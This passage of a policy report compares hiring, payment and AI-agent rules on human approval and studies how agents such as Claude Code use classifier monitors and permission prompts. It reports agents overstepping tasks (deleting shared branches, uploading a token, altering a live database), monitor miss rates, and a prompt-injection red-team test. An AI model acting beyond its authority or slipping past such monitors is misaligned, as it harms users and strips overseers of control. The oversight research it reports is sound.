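Lawmakers have meanwhile tried to loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025. Companies there may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data.

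The British Act also supplies the missing test by defining a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". This clarifies the aim, though a court would still have to decide what counts as meaningful. Looser rules could reduce rubber-stamping, because a company that may lawfully automate a decision has less reason to hire someone to approve it as a formality.

### New York's hiring law and the way out of it

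New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains on its official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, that an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

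The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the law.

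Nothing in the law requires a person to review a rejection. Human judgment matters because it can take a tool out of the law's scope. Under the city's rules, the duties apply only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

Suppose an employer's written policy gives equal weight to the agent's score, the CV and the cover letter. The score doesn't outweigh the other two, so the employer can conclude that no audit is needed. But if 2,000 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 50 applications with the highest scores, the policy is accurate only for those 50, because the agent has rejected the other 1,950 by score alone.

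The best evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The researchers trained 155 students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023. The researchers verified the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
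|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may send notices by email or hide their audits deep in their websites. Because each employer decides whether its tool is covered, an outsider can't tell a lawful absence from an unlawful one, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Their sample also came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

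Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' messages, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some may be right, but if most employers with hiring software can give that answer, whether the law applies depends on how they describe their hiring process.

A later and larger search found much the same. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The audits also had serious gaps, such as missing data on applicants' race and sex.

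### Why publishing could cost more than hiding

New York's fines looked serious, at up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for one that continued. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), a firm facing that maximum would find the audit worthwhile even if its chance of being fined that amount were only 1 in 27.

The actual chance was probably much lower. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The department waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. It checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.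 If all 17 were real, the department missed about 94% of them, a higher share than most of the tired or hurried reviewers described earlier missed.

Publishing an audit could also create legal risk, because a rejected applicant could use a bad impact ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, even though the ratio itself doesn't violate Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results also had good reason not to publish. In the earlier comparison of costs, L normally gives a firm a reason to comply, but here part of it gave employers a reason not to.

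The law did change some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some gave up hiring tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. People presumably took over sorting applicants in those cases, which would be a real increase in human judgment, but nobody knows whether they made better decisions.

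Enforcement may now improve. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could reveal that a recruiter sees only the top 50 applications. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

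This makes New York a useful test over the next year or two. If many more audits appear while the definition of a covered tool stays the same, weak enforcement was the main problem, but if employers keep answering that a person decides, the main problem was the definition.

Article 22 of the GDPR and New York City's Local Law 144 both tie their duties to the absence of human judgment, which rewards a company for adding some on paper. The EU AI Act avoids this loophole because Article 14 ties its duty to the use of the system and, on the Commission's reading, a ranking tool remains high-risk even when a recruiter is involved.

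### South Korea's first year

South Korea already has a duty that resembles Article 14. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires firms that offer "high-impact" AI to have people manage and supervise it. The listed uses include hiring and loan screening. Firms must also plan for risks, prepare to explain the system's results and keep records of the measures they take. The Act is much less specific than Article 14 about what a supervisor must be able to do, such as reverse an output or stop the system.

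Its penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and a firm that fails to supervise its system can be fined only if it ignores an order from the science ministry to correct the violation. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

For now, a Korean employer that lets an agent reject applicants unsupervised faces about as much financial pressure as a Japanese one. The Korean ministry can investigate and issue orders, which Japan's ministries cannot do under their guidelines, and many firms will comply because the duty is law. But the duty has applied for less than a year, without fines, which is too short a time to show much about its effect on products. Corrective orders would be the first useful evidence, because the ministry would have to identify in each one what a particular system lacked.

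### A check that stops the payment

Payments provide the clearest example of a law that put a human step into products. Since September 2019, EU law has required strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that the payer starts. The payer must give at least two of these three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint.

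For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to the exact amount and payee. If a criminal changes the amount from ¥20,000 to ¥50,000, or the equivalent in euros, after the payer has approved it, the approval is no longer valid. The gate that Hossain and colleagues describe likewise ties a reviewer's approval to the details she saw.

Passing the law did not change online shops by itself. Many weren't ready in September 2019, and regulators let them postpone the change for card payments until the end of 2020. Banks in several countries then began refusing unauthenticated payments in stages, starting with larger payments. A shop that hadn't updated its checkout lost sales, so it had an urgent reason to call its payment provider even without a visit from an inspector.

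Liability also gives payment firms a reason to require strong authentication. If a bank doesn't require it, the firms that run the payment system generally bear the loss from an unauthorized payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

Card fraud fell as the rule took effect, from 0.036% of the value of card payments in 2019 to 0.028% in 2021, the lowest share since the European Central Bank's records began. But the pandemic changed how people shopped in those years, and banks were improving their fraud detection anyway, so the rule can't account for the whole decline.

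In 2024 the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority reported that the rate of card fraud was about ten times higher when the other party to the payment was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required. International payments are riskier for other reasons too, but those reasons probably don't explain the whole difference, so it is further evidence that strong authentication reduces fraud.

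The rule also deals with the problem of too many prompts. A payment provider may skip authentication for a low-risk online card payment if its measured fraud rate is low enough:

| Size of payment | Highest fraud rate allowed | Fraud per €1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% | €1.30 |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% | €0.60 |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% | €0.10 |

A provider must earn the right to skip checking with the customer, and it can lose that right if fraud rises. The same design could suit an AI agent. The furniture agent might place orders below ¥50,000 by itself as long as audits find almost no mistakes among them, and go back to asking the manager if the error rate rises. This would use her time much better than asking her about every small purchase.

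### Japan's card guidelines

Japan reached a similar result by a different legal route. A council of card companies, merchants and other businesses writes the country's credit card security guidelines, which carry no penalties of their own. But the Instalment Sales Act requires card companies and merchants to take the measures needed to prevent fraud, and the economy ministry treats the guidelines as the practical standard for meeting that duty. A merchant may use another method if it protects customers equally well.

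Under the guidelines, online merchants were in principle to introduce EMV 3-D Secure, a system that lets the card issuer check who is paying, by the end of March 2025. Fraud losses reached a record of about ¥55.5 billion in 2024, the last full year before the deadline. The firms that connect merchants to the card networks must investigate the merchants and press them to fix weaknesses, and a merchant that refuses can lose the ability to take cards.

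The economy ministry knows this method well and is also one of the two ministries responsible for the *AI Guidelines for Business*. The card guidelines are as easy to revise as the AI guidelines, but a statute backs them and private firms do most of the checking. A Japanese AI law could refer to the AI guidelines in the same way. But this would achieve little with the present text, because a statute would not make a duty to "consider" human judgment any easier to check.

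### What a confirmed payment proves

Authentication shows that the right person agreed to a payment, but it doesn't show that she thought about it. If the furniture manager used her fingerprint to approve every order without considering any of them, each one would still pass the EU's test.

Criminals exploit this difference. In one common fraud, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and persuades her to send money to a "safe" account. She enters the password, confirms the amount on her phone and approves the transfer herself. The technical checks all work as designed, but strong authentication was not built to stop this kind of fraud, which European authorities have warned is growing.

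The payment evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that a law can make millions of products wait for a particular person to act before money moves. That would still be valuable for the furniture agent, since the company's original problem was that nobody saw the order.

### Why checkouts changed and hiring software mostly didn't

Three differences probably explain much of the contrast. First, a machine can check whether a payment carries the valid authentication that the payment rule requires. Second, banks enforce the rule on every transaction, and supervisors collect fraud figures from them. Third, a payment that fails the check doesn't go through, so a shop can't simply ignore the rule.

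In New York, employers decided for themselves whether the requirement applied, the enforcer rarely checked, and the hiring tool worked just as well without an audit. Article 22 was better enforced, because drivers, borrowers and a few authorities pursued companies through the courts. But it is difficult to check whether human involvement is "meaningful", and software can close a driver's account or refuse a loan long before the case reaches a judge.

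The payment rule may also have succeeded because the industry had reasons to authenticate payments before the law required it. Banks lose money to fraud, and customers notice unfamiliar payments on their statements and complain. An employer loses little when its agent wrongly rejects a good applicant, and neither the employer nor the applicant may ever discover the mistake. The rule's success in payments therefore can't prove that the same three features would work in hiring.

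Technical controls would make a duty of human review harder to evade. Software could block an AI hiring agent from sending a rejection without a code from a named recruiter, and limit how many codes the recruiter can issue in an hour. A vendor could build both controls without first defining "meaningful" review, and an inspector could test them in an afternoon.

Article 14 has some of what this would need. Authorities will be able to order a non-compliant system off the market, but only after they find the fault. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so a system could keep running after it stops complying. The recruiter's code would be a stronger safeguard because it would apply to each rejection, with or without an inspector.

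## How deployed agents ask for approval, and why

In some AI agents already on sale, the software around the model holds an action until something releases it, as the recruiter's code does. The best-documented example is Claude Code, an agent made by the American company Anthropic to write programs and run commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, a person released most of its riskier actions, but a second AI model now usually does so.

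### From a proposed action to a log entry

In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel copies of a software project. The agent found the copies on a shared server and tried to delete a batch of them, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the newer system, auto mode, handles such a request:

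1. The agent proposes an action, known as a tool call, which the surrounding software can carry out or refuse.
2. Fixed rules sort the proposals. Reading files goes ahead, and so does editing files inside the project, where the user can easily undo a change. Users can add rules of their own.
3. A second model, called a classifier, reviews most of the rest, including commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about actions that this first check flags.
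4. The software runs the action, or blocks it and tells the agent why. The agent then usually looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the person.

The last step is keeping a record. According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, users can turn on a debug log that includes each request to the classifier and the model that handled it. To judge a reviewer, an inspector would also need to know what appeared on the reviewer's screen, how long she looked at it and what she chose.

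The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get a command approved. A human reviewer is usually exposed to their influence, because the agent's own account is the easiest thing for her to read.

The two-stage check trades safety for fewer interruptions. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But in a separate set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

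For a purchasing agent, a fixed rule could hold every order above ¥200,000 for approval, and a classifier could flag large orders split into smaller ones.

The software also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. If a company runs Claude Code in the background without choosing a mode, the software blocks any action that needs approval unless the company has arranged another way to approve it.

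### Where judgment gets lost

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users approve them without checking. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

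Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer is perfect for the first 50 requests, which looks much too optimistic for this kind of work.

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring their approval for every command it passed would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

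The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also benefits if customers prefer auto mode, and it did not report how many harmless commands each side blocked in this test. Despite these limits, 13.6% is far below the 45% that Hossain and colleagues' reviewers caught with the weakest screen. One likely reason is that those reviewers had no other task, while the testers were trying to write software. Most people who see approval prompts at work are also busy with another task.

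People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of those rejections probably concern quality rather than danger. But a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, while a request for a single action may show only a line of code. Similarly, a manager would find it easier to judge "replace the chairs in the meeting room, for about ¥180,000" than a product code and a total.

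Standing permissions let an agent run commands without asking the user each time. A user who clicks "don't ask again" after judging one command also approves others that she hasn't seen. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

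The design of the controls can also lead users to approve a plan by accident. In the command-line version, pressing Shift and Tab normally switches between permission modes, but it approves a plan if one is waiting for approval. The Anthropic documentation tells users to press Escape first, but users who haven't read it may not know to do this.

The person who approves may also know too little to judge what the agent recommends. A handbook from the Japanese industry group MCPC (2026) describes a company whose sales staff changed jobs so often that they lacked product knowledge. The company built an agent that asks about a customer's needs and recommends a product. The salesperson still decides what to offer, but she uses the agent because she doesn't know the products well, so she may not notice a bad recommendation. An experienced colleague could check a sample of the recommendations.

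### What waits for a person in current products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests of their own. Some of the products will have changed since then, as Claude Code has.

The Index covers general-purpose agents, so it leaves out specialized Japanese business software such as Bakuraku, an accounting agent that the ministry's secretariat listed in its December 2025 paper on updating the Japanese guidelines.

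| Agent | What waits for a person | When an action goes ahead without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (coding, late 2026) | Actions that the user's own rules reserve for a person, and cases where the classifier keeps blocking the agent | The fixed rules or the classifier allow it |
| ChatGPT Agent (web tasks and shopping) | Sensitive steps, such as checkout | The step does not count as sensitive |
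| Perplexity Comet (web browsing) | Nothing, once the task has started | Always |
| HubSpot Breeze (office workflows) | Actions, by default | The customer turns approval off, or an event starts the agent automatically |
| Bakuraku (expense claims) | The secretariat describes checks and feedback, not payments | The agent gives its feedback directly to the employee |

ChatGPT Agent's stop at checkout comes closest to what the furniture manager needs, though she would still have to see the budget and the reason for the order.

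A company using HubSpot can leave approval on while it builds an agent, then connect the agent to an automatic trigger, such as a change in a customer database. The agent can then act in the background without approval. An employer that tested the agent only before connecting the trigger would overestimate its control.

Bakuraku keeps a person involved by limiting what its agent does. The agent compares an expense claim with company rules and earlier claims, then tells the employee what to correct. Someone else can still refuse the claim, just as people could reject a chair that an older purchasing tool recommended. The secretariat's paper does not specify who can refuse the claim or what the agent logs.

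Companies can limit their staff's ability to turn off approval prompts. In Claude Code, an administrator can disable auto mode or the mode that skips prompts, according to Anthropic's settings guide. The company can also write rules that require a person's approval for certain commands, even in auto mode, and rules that forbid commands in every mode. With these settings, a company could enforce most of the December 2025 proposal on high-risk operations, provided it first decided which operations were high-risk.

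OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice between an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read and made 720 attempts against each setup. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded under Full Access and 5.83% under Auto-review, so automatic review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

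No attack succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when those models ran without it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the approval design works. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

### What developers disclose about oversight

Many developers publish too little for a customer to compare oversight properly. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Enterprise agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of entries missing, even though a business that buys one may have to explain its decisions to employees or customers.

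Stop buttons are better documented. For 20 of the 30 agents, developers describe a way to pause or stop the agent. The researchers found no documented way to stop four agents that act on their own, which are Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms only let users stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so a manager who wants to halt one strange order may hesitate because it would also halt everyone else's work.

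The records that agents give users vary more. Ten agents provide a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. For many enterprise agents, public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs. An employer that couldn't monitor them would have a serious problem if a rejected applicant complained.

An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. A short standard form could cover which actions wait for approval, who can change that, and what the log contains.

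### How often people actually step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best usage data. It uses complete Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other firms built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the material instead of letting staff read it.

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
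| New users' sessions that ran with full auto-approval | About 20% |
| The same figure for users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns that new users interrupted | 5% |
| Turns that experienced users interrupted | About 9% |
| Other firms' tool calls with some human involvement | 73% at most |
| Other firms' tool calls that looked irreversible | 0.8% |

A turn is the work an agent does between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets the first four rows as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. This report calls that a move from approval steps to monitoring.

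The reasons for the interruptions only partly support that reading. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was clearly about stopping something harmful. Users were checking whether the work was going well, which doesn't show that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

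People were also involved in a smaller share of tool calls on harder tasks, 67% on the most complex compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Article 14 requires oversight that matches a system's risk and autonomy. Complexity isn't the same as risk, but these figures don't show people adding oversight as agents take on more complex tasks.

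The 73% is an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none and rarely missed it where it existed. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can test the result before using it, so the figures may not hold for hiring or purchasing.

The last row is the most useful for design. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that stopped before each of them would ask for approval once every 125 actions on average. Based on the earlier calculation of review workload, reviewers could manage that many requests. The estimate depends on Claude's judgment of what counts as irreversible, and the share would be different for a purchasing agent. But it suggests that a company can require approval for the actions that matter most without requiring it for every action.

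Anthropic collected these figures while Claude Code still asked for approval by default. The company has since changed that default, so the figures apply to an earlier design.

### Why Anthropic stopped asking by default

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change, starting with past incidents. Those in its internal log included an agent uploading an engineer's access token to a shared computer cluster and another trying to change a live database. The company built auto mode to catch actions like these.

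The second reason is that many users had already switched the prompts off, which left no check at all. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement for such users. Anthropic concedes that it may be a step back for someone who reads every command carefully.

The third is output. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. They may have been more active to begin with, but the figure is a strong selling point.

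Auto mode was optional when Anthropic introduced it and was off by default in the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, and it is now the built-in default for most interactive sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. The published test results cover only Claude Code, so they provide weaker support for the change in apps that people use for ordinary office work, where a sent email is harder to undo than an edit to a program.

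The change also affects an agent's own pauses to ask questions, which Anthropic in February called an important kind of oversight. According to the current documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This may suit a long coding job, but it removes a chance for the user to notice a misunderstanding.

The August announcement does not mention the EU AI Act or Japan's guidelines. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* puts keeping humans in control first among the company's own principles for agents. That principle is compatible with both the old default and the new one, so it can't explain the change either.

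The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules on 27 July 2026 probably did not enable Anthropic to drop human approval, although the company announced the new default 11 days later. Anthropic had been testing auto mode for months, and Article 14 would probably not have applied anyway, because ordinary coding is usually not a high-risk use.

Japan's guidelines provide a similar test. The December 2025 paper that proposed mandatory approval named Claude Code as an example of an agent. The ministries had dropped that proposal by March 2026, and Claude Code moved further from human approval in August, but nothing suggests that one caused the other.

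### Security standards and a health privacy setting

Security and privacy standards are easier to find in agents' documentation. Developers document compliance with at least one such standard or certification for 25 of the 30 agents in the Index, but refer to an AI safety framework for only 15. HubSpot's list includes the GDPR and HIPAA, an American health privacy law. Large customers often require such evidence before they buy, so vendors have a direct reason to produce it.

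These standards mostly concern data security, and a vendor can meet them without building a good approval step. They may still encourage access limits and logs, which help a reviewer. The Index doesn't show whether any of the standards led a developer to add an approval step.

In Claude Code, organizations that use the HIPAA configuration start in Manual mode, in which a person approves most commands and file changes, while other organizations start in auto mode. This difference is the closest thing in these products' documents to a law changing how much human approval the software requires by default.

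This example is still weak evidence. Anthropic's documentation doesn't give a reason for the different default, and the reason could be how the classifier handles health data rather than human judgment. Users in these organizations can also switch to auto mode, or even to the mode that skips prompts. But the example shows that a vendor can easily give one group of customers a different default.

### What would prove a legal effect

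A convincing test would compare products that a rule covers with similar products that it doesn't, before and after the rule. For approval steps, the calculation would be:

effect = (change where the rule applies) − (change where it does not)

In an invented example, the share of hiring agents sold in the EU that hold rejections for a recruiter's approval rises from 20% to 60% after Article 14 applies, while the share outside the EU rises from 20% to 30% over the same period. The increases are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the law is 30 points.

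This comparison fails if vendors sell the same version everywhere. The share would then rise from 20% to 60% both inside and outside the EU, and the estimate would be zero even if the law had caused the whole change. Researchers could avoid this by comparing hiring agents with purchasing agents, which Article 14 usually doesn't cover. If the share among purchasing agents rose only from 20% to 30%, the estimate would again be 30 points.

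Even that might be too low, because a vendor that builds a hold for its hiring agent may reuse it in its purchasing agent. Release notes or compliance documents that mention Article 14 would help confirm the cause. So would a change that closely follows the legal text, such as a new stop control in exactly the products the law covers.

No published before-and-after comparison of agents' approval steps appears to exist for either the EU Act or Japan's guidelines. For Article 14, nobody could complete one before December 2027. The Index could supply part of the baseline, but it excludes agents built for a single field, such as hiring. Someone would need to record how those agents work now, before Article 14 applies to them.

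### Whether EU rules spread through global products

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can shape products around the world. A company that can't afford to leave the European market has to follow EU rules. If making separate versions costs more than making one strict version, the company may sell the strict one everywhere.

AI agents meet part of this description. Japanese and European companies often buy the same products. MCPC's examples of general-purpose agents for Japanese firms are Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google Workspace with Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise. Most of the 30 agents in the Index also depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If one of these companies built a better approval step for Europe, Japanese customers could receive it in the next update without any change in Japanese law.

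This argument is weakest on the cost of separate versions. A car maker may save money by building one engine for every market, but an agent's default is only a setting. Anthropic already varies it by software version and customer configuration, and it introduced the new default at different times for different plans. A vendor could set its hiring agent to hold rejections for approval when the employer is in Paris and send them automatically when the employer is in Osaka.

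Building the hold is more expensive, because engineers have to make the agent wait safely, show the reviewer the right facts and record her answer. Once they have built it, leaving it out of the Japanese version would save little. EU law is therefore more likely to spread the approval feature to Japan than to make requiring approval the default there.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that a developer can choose how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of its capability. The products above support this. ChatGPT Agent stopped at checkout and Comet did not, although both could use websites on their own and the same laws applied to both companies in most of their markets. OpenAI may have added the stop to avoid complaints about unwanted purchases or to meet payment rules, but the Index doesn't give a reason.

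On present evidence, commercial reasons explain more about these approval designs than AI law does. Anthropic has documented the incidents, user habits and productivity gains behind its change, but no comparable evidence connects any of the designs to the EU Act or Japan's guidelines. This could change once Article 14 applies. Law can also work through commercial pressure, as when a hospital refuses to buy software that lacks a health privacy configuration.

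Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its own test supports that view. But the objection mostly does not apply to Article 14, which generally accepts monitoring. A vendor that replaced the recruiter with a classifier could reduce the number of wrongful rejections, but Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, so the vendor would still have to give the recruiter a workable way to do so.

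Any benefit of EU law to the furniture buyer in Japan is likely to be indirect. If the vendor sells a general office agent and the Commission's broad reading of "intended purpose" prevails, the vendor may build a hold that works for any action, including a purchase, unless it excludes high-risk uses. Even if the vendor offers the hold in Japan, it may be off by default, and someone at the company would have to turn it on, set the limit at ¥200,000 and have requests sent to the manager responsible for the budget.
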